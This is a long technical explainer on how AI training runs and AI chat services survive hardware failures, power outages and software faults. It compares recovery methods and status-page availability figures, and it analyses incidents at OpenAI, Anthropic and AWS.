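In-memory copies don't always have such low overhead. In *FAILBENCH*, Aljbab and Barrak (2026) deliberately crashed training jobs under seven ways of dividing the work between GPUs. In-memory copies slowed training by 3.7% to 176%, and no recovery method was best for every arrangement. In one common arrangement, where GPUs pass gradients around a ring, ordinary disk checkpoints slowed training least, by 0.5%, while in-memory copies were the fastest to restore, at about 17 milliseconds. Fast restoring saved little time when the processes needed several seconds to reconnect. They used only eight older GPUs and estimated some restore times from a model, so their percentages may not hold for large clusters.

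To shorten restarts, ByteDance keeps warm standbys, servers that have passed their checks, loaded the software and gone into a low-power sleep. The company estimates how often a server fails, assumes that failures are independent, and keeps enough standbys to cover 99% of cases. A job on 1,024 servers needs four standbys, a margin of 0.4%. This is far below the toy grid's 37.5% because each server is a small part of the cluster and a short pause does little harm. In tests, the standbys cut restart time by a factor of up to 10.87. They don't cover the loss of a network switch, which can disconnect 32 servers at once. ByteDance considers that rare and finds the extra servers when it happens.

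The system must also identify which server to replace, and a hung job often leaves no error message. ByteDance's software compares what each process was doing when the job stopped and removes the whole group of servers that looks different. In a 9,600-GPU job, that can mean removing eight servers to eliminate one or two bad ones, which wastes less computing time than leaving thousands of GPUs idle during a diagnosis.

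Some failures can be fixed without replacing hardware. Across 19 large ByteDance jobs, restarting on the same machines fixed 22.7% of failures, much as reclosing the breakers usually restores a power line. Retrying doesn't help if the fault is permanent. On a 504-GPU cluster that trained a Korean model, Lablup found that automatic retries eventually succeeded in four of 12 cases. Operators there also excluded servers they suspected of faults, and three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the exclusions.

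*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) presents a faster way to restart training when the hardware still works. A separate process holds the model's state in the GPU's memory, so the state survives when the training process crashes, and a standby process on the same GPU takes over. On clusters of up to 72 GPUs, recovery was 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as with the best checkpoint-based methods. In a simulation of 131,072 GPUs with a recoverable failure every ten minutes, training stayed productive more than 95% of the time. If a GPU needs repair or a reset, the job still has to go back to a checkpoint.

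### Continuing with fewer machines

Restarting only part of the cluster after a failure is faster still. Salpekar and colleagues divided 98,000 GPUs into 12 replicas of the model, each with 8,192 GPUs and its own share of the data. The replicas exchange gradients at the end of every step. When a GPU fails, only its replica stops, and the other 11 continue with one-twelfth less computing power.

The stopped replica then restarts with a replacement GPU and copies the current weights from a healthy replica while the others train the next step. At the end of that step it contributes a gradient of zero, because it hasn't trained on anything. Adding zero doesn't change the total, so every replica applies the same update and finishes the step with the same weights.

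Salpekar and colleagues tested this by killing one replica. The others stalled for about three minutes, including 45 seconds caused by software that prevents sudden changes in the cluster's power use and another 45 seconds caused by a bug. When the replica came back, the cluster stalled again for about 100 seconds. The team has since fixed the bug and found a way to avoid the power-related delay, so it expects each failure to stall training for about three minutes in total. With a failure every 18 minutes, that would raise useful training time from 44% to 80%. The stalls measured in the test would give a little over 70%, and the team had not repeated the test with the fixes. It also checked whether losing replicas harms the finished model, but only on 256 GPUs and much smaller models. Training fluctuated a little more but reached the same quality.

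Some stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, tolerate failures more easily. Reinforcement learning often follows training on a large body of text. Copies of the model attempt tasks, and a separate trainer adjusts the weights according to the results. Reflection AI ran this stage on about 10,500 GPUs. When a machine running a copy failed, the system replaced the copy and the trainer kept running. Only a failure in the trainer or the coordinating software forced a full restart. Automatic recovery resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures. One large fault took down several racks of servers and destroyed about 7% of a batch of attempts, a loss Reflection AI considered acceptable.

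Lee and colleagues go further with SPARe, a method that has the machines do extra work in advance. Ordinary replication has two or more groups of machines process the same data, so losing one group loses no work, but each extra copy repeats all the computation. SPARe also assigns each batch of data to several groups, but has them process only as many batches as they need to cover all the data. After a failure, the surviving groups reorder their batches to fill the gap. SPARe uses two to three times the normal computation, even when up to 20 groups share each batch.

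In a simulated cluster of 600,000 GPUs with a failure every five minutes and an hour for each restart, SPARe finished training 40% to 50% sooner than ordinary replication, but still took more than twice as long as a run with no failures. With checkpoints alone, the job made almost no progress because it rarely finished restarting before the next failure. The one-hour restart is an assumption about a cluster that nobody has built. Lee and colleagues compared SPARe with replication, so the result doesn't show that it would beat Meta's method. Because GPUs are the most expensive equipment in the data center, duplicating the work makes sense only if restarts would otherwise take up most of the time.

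### Can the building do with less backup?

A training run that can already recover from several failures a day can also recover from a power cut. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* describes Fairwater, an AI data center near Atlanta, as capable of "4×9 availability at 3×9 cost", meaning 99.99% availability for the price of 99.9%. Microsoft chose the site partly for its reliable grid supply and left out on-site generation, battery backup and duplicate power feeds for the GPUs, which made the site cheaper and quicker to build. Storage and network equipment may still have backup. The site has some energy storage to smooth out swings in power demand.

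The figures support this design. Moving from 99.9% to 99.99% availability gains about eight hours a year, or 0.09% of the time, while Reflection AI lost 23% of its run to other problems and even ByteDance lost 3%. Availability figures leave out the time lost to restarting. A voltage dip lasting a tenth of a second barely affects availability, but it could set training back an hour if the servers' own power supplies can't carry them through it. Ten such dips a year would waste about ten hours, still only around 0.1% of the year. Microsoft's 99.99% is what the design can achieve, and the company has not published an outage record for the site.

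Other developers still install generators. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* reports that the plans for one site built for Anthropic include 238 emergency diesel generators. Under US air pollution rules, a gigawatt-scale site can run its diesel generators for only a few hours a year before it faces much stricter permits. Diesel can therefore cover a short outage but can't replace an unreliable main supply.

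*Resiliency Requirements for AI training Deployments* (O'Neil, 2025) describes a discussion between the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, and ten companies from finance, manufacturing, healthcare and data center hosting. The participants expected the cost of GPUs to rule out spare machines, and thought that building-level backup might be critical for companies that need results quickly. They warned that if a whole site goes down, the model can be lost and training has to start again. A company can avoid that loss far more cheaply by keeping a recent checkpoint at another site. The participants also warned that if a site isn't built so that staff can service any part of it while it runs, maintenance could stop or slow the work for weeks. Checkpoints can't make up for that lost computing time.

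Microsoft doesn't apply the Atlanta approach everywhere. Malik (2026), in *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, reports that Microsoft requires 99.999% reliability, or about five minutes of outage a year, from a planned 2.67-gigawatt campus in West Texas. The developer said the extra engineering had delayed the start of power delivery from 2027 to 2028. The Atlanta site is meant to handle a range of AI work, and a building lasts much longer than any one training run. If Microsoft later used the site mainly to serve customers, the missing backup would matter more.

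### When the site makes its own power

Fairwater's design depends on a very reliable grid connection, and many developers don't want to wait years for one. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* cites a count of 59 data centers that plan to generate their own power, with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts. Another firm tracks 12 projects that would use on-site generation as their main supply.

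A site with only a few generators, like the toy grid, needs a lot of spare capacity to cover a breakdown. When the turbines at a Virginia data center went out of service for 24 hours in July 2026, the site ran on diesel. Axios also mentions reports that the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment.

Training makes these problems worse because all the GPUs calculate and pause together, so the whole site's power demand jumps up and down. One executive told Malik that AI computing can briefly use 50% more power than a facility's design capacity. On the grid, many thousands of other customers and generators help absorb such swings, but at an isolated site a few engines have to follow them. Several of the more than three dozen power experts Malik interviewed said that cranks had broken off small gas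 engines at data centers. One person said that turbines had cracked at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, and that batteries there now reduce the strain. Batteries used to smooth the swings have sometimes worn out within weeks or months.

An anonymous source who works on financing data centers told Malik that some are running only about 80% of the time. The figure covers more than self-powered sites, so it can't show how much on-site generation is to blame. If it's right, power and equipment problems at those sites waste more time than all the GPU failures in ByteDance's run. Reflection AI also had several power events that disabled its entire fleet. The building's power supply matters little to a training run at 99.9% availability but a great deal at 80%.

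### An interruptible customer

Utilities have long sold cheaper power to customers who agree to be cut off when supply is short. A training run suits such a contract because its owner can save the work and resume later. With a minute's notice, the run in the earlier example could save its state and lose no completed work. Without notice, it would lose about ten minutes of work on average. Epoch AI describes data centers that gain access to extra power by agreeing to cut their demand sharply during peaks, for 1% to 5% of the time. Because each restart can take up to an hour, however long the cut lasts, a few long cuts would suit a training run better than many short ones.

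A hospital can't accept such a deal because it can't pause a patient's care and resume the next day, and losing power to its critical circuits can kill someone. Interrupting a training run costs money roughly in line with the time lost, with no point at which the loss suddenly becomes catastrophic. The loss can still be large. Malik reports estimates of lost revenue from thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars per minute of downtime, depending on the data center and its work. But the owner is weighing only money, and can reasonably decide that a generator costs more than the outages it would prevent.

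Once a model is trained and answering requests, an outage leaves its users waiting, and checkpoints don't help them. The companies at the Uptime Institute's discussion agreed that resilience becomes more critical at that stage.

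## What takes AI services down, and what keeps them running?

An AI service can go down even when its GPUs are working, because each request passes through several other systems on its way to the model and back.

### The path of one request

When someone opens Claude or ChatGPT to ask a question, the service first signs them in, sometimes through another company such as Apple or Google. A gateway accepts the request, and a load balancer chooses a replica to answer it. On that replica, an inference engine, the software that loads the weights and runs the model, generates the answer. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes this arrangement at Microsoft. A separate control plane sets the servers' configuration and the rules for routing traffic. The answer usually comes back in pieces, often through a filter that blocks harmful content, and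 the service saves the conversation in a database.

Any of these steps can fail while the replicas are healthy:

- **Login.** In November 2026, Sign in with Apple failed on Claude's iPhone app for 66 hours, mainly for new accounts, according to the incident log of Anthropic (2026).
- **Routing.** A load balancer can keep sending requests to an engine that can't serve them. Ranganathan and colleagues blame gaps in monitoring for this, and nearly three quarters of the serious incidents they studied showed up as general server errors.
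- **The replica.** It can crash, run out of memory or fall behind. Anthropic's newest models returned overload errors for four minutes on 10 November.
- **The reply.** At Microsoft, the front end sometimes gave up on a long request and reported an error, although the engine went on to finish the answer. Filters can also block harmless answers or pass harmful ones. They caused 3.8% of the serious incidents that Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, analyzed at Microsoft.

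Anthropic's services failed in stages on 29 September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026), engineers brought the first errors under control after 36 minutes, and existing conversations mostly worked again. A second fault then stopped many people from signing in or starting new chats, so Anthropic asked users who were still signed in not to sign out. Some messages from that hour may not have been saved.

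When a request must pass through several steps that fail independently, the availability of the whole path is the product of the steps' availabilities. If a request needs six such steps, each available 99.9% of the time, the path is available 99.4% of the time, or down about 52 hours a year. Adding replicas to one step so that it never failed would cut that only to about 44 hours, because the other five steps would still fail.

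### How much downtime the providers report

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish availability for every part of their service on a status page. The OpenAI figures below date from late November 2026. The Claude figures date from early September and come from Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. Both sets cover roughly the previous 90 days, so the last column projects the same rate over a full year.

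| Service | Published availability | Outage in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, all 16 components | 99.26% | 65 hours |
| ChatGPT, conversations only | 99.95% | 4.4 hours |
| OpenAI's APIs, which other software uses to reach its models | 99.97% | 2.6 hours |
| claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service | 99.4% | 53 hours |
| Claude API | 99.5% | 44 hours |

Electricity regulators measure the average time each customer spends without power. This is typically about two hours a year in the United States, outside major storms, and around a quarter of an hour in Germany. By these figures, even ChatGPT's conversations fail for longer than the American grid, and claude.ai for about 25 times as long.

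Claude's availability has been improving. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) put the Claude API at about 99.05% for the 90 days to late April, which it called substandard for business customers. Anthropic reported 99.17% in June (Anthropic, 2026) and 99.46% in late August (Anthropic, 2026). ChatGPT's overall availability has fallen, from the 99.91% that OpenAI (2026) reported for the winter to 99.64% in early September and 99.26% in late November. Over the same period, OpenAI's list of ChatGPT components grew from 12 to 16, so part of the fall may come from counting more components.

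### What a status page counts

The comparison with electricity is rough because the two industries measure outages differently. Britain's power cut of August 2019 affected about 1.1 million of some 30 million customers for up to 45 minutes, so it added less than two minutes to the national average outage time per customer. Status pages account for the number of users affected only through broad labels. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual convention, in which a major outage counts in full and a partial outage counts at 30% of its length. Under that rule, Britain's 45 minutes would count as 13.5 if classed as a partial outage. GitHub, the software-hosting company, uses the same weights and counts "degraded performance" as no downtime.

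These weights can change the result a great deal. Chu and colleagues counted 3,017 minutes of Claude outages between July 2023 and August 2024, nearly all partial. Counted in full, these outages give an availability of 99.5%, or 44 hours of downtime a year. The weights reduce the total to 983 minutes, which would raise availability to 99.84% and cut yearly downtime to 14 hours.

The two companies may not use the same rule now. OpenAI's page runs on incident.io's software, which counts a partial outage in full, according to its documentation, *uptime calculation*. Anthropic's page runs on Atlassian's Statuspage. An Atlassian employee, answering Hulamani (2021) in *How do Stauspage calculate Availability*, said that only partial and major outages affect the figure. If Anthropic still applies the 30% discount, the gap between Claude and ChatGPT conversations is wider than the table suggests.

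Under either rule, the label given to an incident matters most. IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) records an incident that affected ChatGPT conversations for 4 hours 24 minutes. A day later, OpenAI showed 99.95% uptime for conversations over 90 days, which allows only about 65 minutes of downtime. Most of the incident therefore can't have counted as downtime, probably because OpenAI labelled it degraded performance. OpenAI gave the same label to another fault on 5 December, although some users' conversations were failing (*Elevated errors in ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

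An overall uptime figure can also make a service look worse than it is for most people. ChatGPT's overall figure is 99.26%, while its worst component has 99.55%. That would fit a rule that counts the whole group as down whenever any component is down. For someone who only chats, the figure for conversations is more relevant. OpenAI warns that all its figures are averages across subscription tiers and models.

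Pulsetic's *ChatGPT vs. Claude* uses a broad definition of downtime, counting any time with an open incident, however minor, and puts uptime over 90 days at 73% for ChatGPT and 80% for Claude. User complaints are a useful check, since Notebookcheck found that they often arrive before the official notice. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports Ookla's analysis of complaints to the website Downdetector. Across four AI apps, the number of days on which a service drew more than ten times its usual complaints rose from six in early 2025 to 51 in early 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of them. Complaints depend on how many people use a service and how patient they are, so the counts are better evidence of when trouble happened than of how much there was.

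### Three incidents

On 12 and 13 January 2026, people using Claude Opus 4.5 had about two hours of errors in two incidents. According to Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026), a configuration mismatch between servers made the load balancer send too much traffic to some of them. A fleet can fail this way even when it has enough total capacity. For example, ten servers that can each handle 100 requests a minute can handle 800 between them if each receives 80. If the load balancer sends three of them twice as much traffic as the others, those three receive about 123 each and overload, while the other seven receive about 62 each and more than a quarter of the fleet's capacity goes unused.

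OpenAI's failure four weeks later was a true shortage of capacity. On 10 February, paid ChatGPT plans had elevated errors for 105 minutes because one group of servers running GPT-5.2 couldn't meet the morning's demand. OpenAI (2026) said the group had not fully recovered from an earlier reallocation of engines, so it had less spare capacity than expected. A grid operator likewise has to rebuild its reserve after using it.

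Engineers began refusing some requests, switched off some automatic retries, and brought in more engines. Some of the capacity they moved between service tiers was misconfigured for its new use and caused a few more errors, including on the cheaper ChatGPT Go plan, until they removed it. Grid operators rarely have this problem because power from one station can replace power from another, whereas a GPU server can replace another only if it has the right weights, software and settings.

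The third incident began on 19 July, when a cloud provider's maintenance made one copy of a regional database unavailable and the remaining copies couldn't handle the full load. The database supported an internal identity service, so its slow and failed responses spread to other services, and some ChatGPT users couldn't load or continue conversations. OpenAI (2026) found that its automatic failover didn't move enough traffic out of the region, and protective controls began rejecting requests to prevent a worse overload. The errors began at 7:08 a.m. Pacific time. Engineers started moving traffic by hand at about 7:46, and the service had recovered by 8:05.

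This region failed the N-1 test that grid planners apply to every transformer, because losing one component left too little capacity. OpenAI now plans to check explicitly that its services can survive the loss of a database replica. It took 38 minutes to reach the main remedy in this incident, whereas American grid operators have fifteen minutes to restore the balance between supply and demand after a large loss of supply.

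### What causes the outages

Three incidents are too few to show which causes are common, but two studies of Microsoft's records help. Ranganathan and colleagues classified all 156 serious incidents in a model-serving platform from April to June 2025. Chen and colleagues studied serious incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services from 2020 to early 2024 but did not say how many. Neither study uses the five headings below, so the categories match only approximately.

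| Cause | Serving platform, 2025 | Generative-AI services, 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | No category | No category |
| Hardware | Bad servers, about 4% | Worn-out GPUs and other maintenance problems, 17.8% |
| Software, settings and operator mistakes | Model configuration, 16% | Configuration 24.5%, code bugs 21.5%, operator errors 12.7% |
| Control plane | Faulty deployment templates, about 5%; routing, alerts and release problems, 4% | No separate category |
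| Excess demand | Timeouts and exhausted resources, about 42% | No category, but adding capacity or raising limits resolved 11.7% |

Neither study lists power as a cause of failure, whereas it is one at training sites that make their own electricity. Power failures could be hidden under other headings, such as bad servers, and whole-site failures are rare enough that three months of records could miss them. The 42% for excess demand is probably too high, because some timeouts came from long requests that the front end abandoned too early. Even so, overload and faulty settings clearly matter more here than broken machines.

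Failover, or moving traffic elsewhere, resolved only 4.5% of incidents on the serving platform and 2.7% of Chen and colleagues' cases. It is still useful, because when it works automatically nobody records a serious incident. The studies therefore contain only failures that redundancy didn't cover, such as a bad setting on every replica or more requests than all the replicas can handle. Nearly half of the serving platform's incidents ended without any repair while engineers monitored them.

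Finding the cause of an outage often takes longer than fixing it. When ChatGPT went down on 10 April 2024, engineers took 2 hours 43 minutes to identify the problem and ten minutes to put a fix in place, according to Chu and colleagues. At Microsoft, people rather than automatic monitors noticed 38.3% of generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in other cloud services, and generative-AI incidents took about 70% longer to fix on average. Nearly half of those AI services were still in development or preview, so their monitoring may have improved since.

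### Refusing requests and limiting retries

Load shedding works for computers for much the same reason as for grids. Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests a minute and receives 1,100. If it accepts them all, the extra 100 join a queue each minute. After ten minutes the queue holds 1,000 requests, and each new arrival waits a full minute. If the app gives up after a minute, the replicas spend their time on answers that nobody will receive. If the service instead refuses 100 requests a minute on arrival, it can answer the other 1,000 promptly.

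Microsoft's load balancers limit how much work can queue, and they throttle individual customers. Engineers also send long answers piece by piece so the connection doesn't look dead while the model is still generating. For one customer, the share of requests that timed out fell from 2.72% to 0.47% in a month after this change, and Ranganathan and colleagues report similar improvements for others.

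Apps usually retry after an error, which works well when the fault is brief but makes a shortage worse. If apps resend every failed request up to three times, the 1,100 requests a minute grow to about 2,200 attempts. The service still answers only 1,000, and it has to receive, check and reject the rest. This is why OpenAI disabled some retries in February. With a gentler method called back-off, apps wait longer before each new attempt. Britain's local networks reconnected customers in steps in 2019 for a similar reason.

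A service must also choose whom to refuse. Microsoft gives some high-priority customers their own endpoint, a separate address with its own serving capacity, so a surge from everyone else can't crowd them out. Splitting a fleet has a drawback, as it did with the pumping station's two sealed sets. If two groups each need ten replicas and keep one spare, neither can survive losing two replicas without borrowing from the other. The February shortage hit paying customers even though engineers could move capacity from other tiers, and some of the capacity they moved didn't fit.

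Spare replicas protect against broken servers, but not against a faulty update that reaches all of them. Companies therefore release changes in stages, first to a few servers or internal users and then to wider groups, with a check at each stage. If a change is bad, engineers can return to the previous version, which resolved 15.2% of the incidents in Chen and colleagues' study. Staging makes the replicas less alike for a while, which reduces the fraction of failures they share, but the load balancer then has to handle servers with different settings. Anthropic's January incident came from a difference in settings, although Anthropic did not say whether a release had created it.

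### Why spare GPUs are scarce

When a server breaks, Microsoft can restart it or move its work to healthy machines, but Ranganathan and colleagues name spare GPU capacity as the limiting factor. Idle GPUs are expensive because most of a GPU's cost is its purchase price. If an eight-GPU server costs $400,000 and lasts five years, it costs $80,000 a year even when idle. A company that needs 10,000 such servers at its busiest hour and keeps the 15% margin of a typical grid region would pay $120 million a year for the 1,500 extra servers.

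Utilities can hold reserves more cheaply than AI companies because they can keep old or simple power stations for the few days when demand is highest. An old GPU can serve as a reserve only if the model fits on it and runs fast enough. The owner also gives up the revenue an idle GPU could have earned, which is a lot while demand for computing exceeds supply.

An overloaded AI service can slow down somewhat before it fails. On Microsoft's platform, the volume of generated text grew by about 27% between April and June 2025, and the wait for the first piece of an answer rose from 0.21 to 0.27 seconds for requests at the slower end of the normal range. Few users would notice that. Running replicas closer to full therefore saves money on ordinary days but leaves less room for a surge or a broken server.

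### Can training give up its machines?

AI companies already have some interruptible customers. Batch processing gives customers a lower price if they can wait up to a day for their answers. A provider can run that work at night and postpone it during a shortage.

Training uses far more machines, and borrowing them during a shortage wastes much less computing time than keeping a reserve idle. Suppose a service runs short ten times a year for two hours each time, and a training run needs another hour to get back to speed after each pause. The run would lose 30 hours a year, or about 0.3% of its time. An idle reserve of the same size would sit unused for nearly the whole year.

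Switching the machines over quickly is harder. The run has to save its state, and the machines then have to load the serving software and weights and pass their checks before they can take traffic. This will probably take minutes even with preparation, so a small idle reserve would have to cover the start of a surge. Britain's grid relied on a similar mix of fast reserves and slower plants in 2019. Capacity that arrived after twenty minutes could still have helped for most of February's 105-minute shortage.

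Training machines also have to be suitable for serving. A training cluster may have different chips from the serving fleet, or network and storage that are poorly arranged for serving customers. And because an ordinary training run works in lockstep, taking away one server stops all the others. Meta's experimental method of training with 12 replicas would make borrowing easier, since the cluster could lend out one replica's 8,192 GPUs and continue with the other 11. Borrowing from reinforcement learning is easier still, because many of its machines are already running copies of the model.

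In its account of the February incident, OpenAI described the capacity it reallocated as serving capacity and did not say whether any of the additional engines came from training. A utility's interruptible customers agree in advance on a price and on how often they can lose power. An AI company's serving team would need a similar agreement with the training team, because negotiating during an outage could take longer than moving the machines.

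## Does a second region protect an AI service?

Spare machines don't help if they are in the same building that has lost its power or network. Cloud companies therefore spread their equipment over many sites, grouped into regions such as Northern Virginia or the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Each region contains several availability zones, which are separate data centers with their own power and cooling. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives each region at least three zones, up to 100 km apart, according to Briefly's *War in Iran Damages Multiple AWS Data Centers, Challenging Multi-AZ Assumptions*. AWS customers can build applications that move between zones automatically when one fails.

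The zones are close together so that they can keep identical data. Light covers 100 km of optical fiber in about half a millisecond, so a database can wait for another zone to confirm each change before reporting it as saved. Between continents, that wait could exceed a tenth of a second per change. Companies therefore usually copy data between regions after a short delay, so they lose the latest changes if the first region suddenly disappears.

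In an active-active design, two or more regions answer requests at the same time, and when one fails the others take over its users. In a standby design, the second region answers no requests until the first fails. A hot standby has its machines running with the weights loaded, while a cold standby may have only stored copies, so engineers must find and start machines before it can answer requests. An active-active operator also knows that the second region works, because it is already answering requests, whereas a fault in a standby may go unnoticed until the standby is needed.

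### What the second region needs

Copying the weights is the easy part of adding a second region. Reflection AI's Beam has 501 billion parameters, which take up about a terabyte at two bytes each. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, the copy takes about 13 minutes. At typical cloud prices, the transfer costs around $20 and storage costs about the same per month, whereas a server that can run the model costs several hundred thousand dollars. No utility can copy its product this cheaply, although every extra site gives thieves another place to steal the weights.

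The chips in the second region have to be able to run the model. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* lists three families that train and run Claude: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. Using several families protects a company against a defect or shortage in one of them. But an idle TPU can't replace a broken GPU unless engineers have already built and tested a version of the model for it.

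User data is harder to copy than model weights because it keeps changing. Answering a question doesn't alter the weights, so replicas in different regions stay identical without communicating. A conversation changes with every message, and the second region needs an up-to-date copy of it, along with the user's account and files.

The second region also needs its own control plane. If it relies on the first region to authorize sign-ins or route traffic, it will fail when the first region does.

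### How full can each region be?

Suppose a service receives 900 requests a second at its busiest and splits them evenly over three regions, so each handles 300. If one region fails, the other two must handle 450 each. Every region therefore needs capacity for 450 and can normally use at most two thirds of it. With n equal regions, the limit is (n − 1)/n.

| Equal regions | Highest safe load in each | Total capacity needed for 900 requests a second | Capacity beyond need |
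|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1,800 | 100% |
| 3 | 67% | 1,350 | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 1,200 | 33% |
| 6 | 83% | 1,080 | 20% |

If the regions are unequal, the spare capacity has to cover the loss of the largest. If the service must handle 900 requests a second and its largest region can handle 600, the other regions need to handle 900 between them, for a total capacity of 1,500. Grid operators size their reserves to the most severe single contingency for the same reason.

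At the earlier price of $80,000 a year per server, a company that needs 10,000 servers at its peak would spend $400 million a year on the 5,000 extra servers that three regions require. It can recover some of this by running batch work or training on the spare machines. Regions on different continents also reach their peaks at different hours, so servers that are idle at night on one continent can handle afternoon demand on another.

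Two thirds is an upper limit because it leaves the surviving regions full, with no room for a broken server, uneven load balancing or a wave of retries. Each request may also take more work just after the switch, since replicas often keep partial results from earlier in a conversation and the new region has to process the whole conversation again.

### Drones in the Gulf

In early March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones hit two AWS data centers in the UAE. Another strike damaged a third facility in Bahrain without hitting it directly, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The Stack reported that this was apparently the first physical attack on a data center of one of the largest cloud companies. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from fire suppression caused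 more damage.

AWS's UAE region has three zones, and AWS designed its S3 storage service to survive the complete loss of one. S3 kept working normally after one zone lost power at about 4:00 a.m. Pacific time on 1 March. When a second zone failed, customers began to have trouble saving and retrieving data, according to an AWS update reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). The region had met the N-1 criterion but had no protection against a second loss.

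Part of the trouble comes from how databases stay consistent. A common design keeps a copy in each of three zones and accepts a change only if a majority of copies, called a quorum, agree. Two copies can continue without the third, but a single copy must stop accepting changes because it can't detect whether the others have failed or are only unreachable. ClickHouse, a database company, lost quorum in the UAE when a second zone failed, and customers there could no longer add data. It later moved them to other regions and stopped offering the UAE as a region.

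If each of three zones were down 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, two would be down together for about a minute and a half a year, but repairs to the UAE region took months. Separate buildings with separate power protect against fires and floods, but an attacker can target each building in turn, and even 100 km between them is a short distance for a drone.

Bahrain's region had more time between its losses. The first zone went down in March and the second in April. In between, AWS told customers to leave, and most did, according to the AWS updates collected in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*. Grid planners likewise treat a second failure differently if operators have had time to readjust after the first. AWS eventually concluded that it couldn't restore anything stored only in Bahrain, or only in the worst-damaged UAE zone. AWS said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded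 what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

Customers with copies elsewhere recovered much faster. The news site EnterpriseAM moved to another AWS region within days and restored missing data from its own systems. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* notes that remote backups are the customer's responsibility. The customers in these reports were mostly banks, apps and software companies. A model provider in the same buildings would have lost its GPUs and any conversations it hadn't copied, but it could have loaded the same model from another site.

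### One empty address record

Physical distance between sites does not protect a service from a software fault that reaches all of them. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how one such fault disrupted the company's Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025.

DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services use. To reach it, they look up its name in DNS, which returns the numeric addresses of working machines. One program regularly made a new list of these addresses, and three copies of another program, each in a different zone, updated DNS with the lists. Any one copy could do this alone.

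Just before midnight Pacific time on 19 October, one of the three copies was running unusually slowly with an old address list. A second copy put a newer list into effect and began deleting outdated ones. The slow copy then overwrote the new list with its old one, because it had checked that its list was the newest only at the start. The second copy's clean-up deleted that old list, which was now live, and left DynamoDB with no addresses. None of the copies could repair the system after the deletion, so engineers had to fix it by hand. Redundancy made this fault possible, because the fault required one copy to overtake another.

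Engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., but other systems had fallen behind. The software that manages AWS's physical servers has to check in with each one regularly, which it couldn't do without the database. When it tried to catch up with all of them at once, the attempts timed out and went back into the queue, so it made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. Engineers limited incoming work and restarted parts of the software, and it had caught up by 5:28 a.m. New machines could then start, but many had no network connection for hours because of another backlog.

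Automatic failover made the next stage worse. Health checks began failing on new machines whose network settings hadn't arrived yet, so the system took whole zones of load-balancing capacity out of service, leaving some applications with too little to carry their traffic. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic failover, which brought the healthy capacity back. Most services had recovered by about 2:20 p.m., more than fourteen hours after the trouble began, although the original fault had lasted less than three. Engineers restored the last databases in Amazon Redshift, a service for analyzing large datasets, at 4:05 a.m. the next day.

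Machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout. An AI service could have kept its model running in Virginia only if it already had enough replicas loaded, because it could not rely on starting new machines there. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could use them, although changes to and from Virginia arrived late.

The outage also caused problems in other regions. Some customers couldn't sign in to the AWS console in regions outside Virginia. Redshift rejected one type of login in every region for about an hour and a half because a defect made it call a service in Virginia. AWS's support site failed over to another region as designed, but it locked out legitimate users because a system that checks accounts was returning incorrect data. The site could bypass that system if it didn't respond, but it wasn't designed to handle incorrect responses.

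Most faults are smaller. In November 2026 a similar failure to launch machines lasted almost six hours in AWS's Tokyo region. AWS (2026) reported that it mainly affected one zone, that running machines were unaffected, and that customers could start new ones in the other two zones.

### Three chatbots on one morning

On 3 September 2026, Claude, ChatGPT and Grok all had errors within a few hours of one another. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, owns Grok and runs it partly from the Colossus data centers in Memphis. The times below are Pacific. The start time of Claude's errors comes from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, and the other times come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

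| Service | Errors began | Errors ended | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | about 6:23 a.m. | by 9:16 a.m. | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 a.m. | about 10:00 a.m. | An outage at the Memphis site |
| ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | about 7:43 a.m. | Fix at about 8:17 a.m., with more errors later | A routing error |

Nobody has established a common cause. There is reason to suspect one for Claude, because Anthropic rents capacity in Memphis. In May it agreed to use all of the Colossus 1 data center, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and over 300 megawatts of power. SpaceXAI also apologized to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. But Anthropic has not linked its fault to Memphis. Claude's errors began slightly before Grok's and ended about 45 minutes earlier, which is weak evidence against a link because status pages often record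 when a company noticed a problem rather than when it started.

The evidence linking ChatGPT's outage to the others is weaker still. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* mentions speculation on X that people leaving Grok and Claude had overloaded ChatGPT. An influx of users can overload a rival with little spare capacity, but OpenAI blamed a routing error and fixed it in about half an hour.

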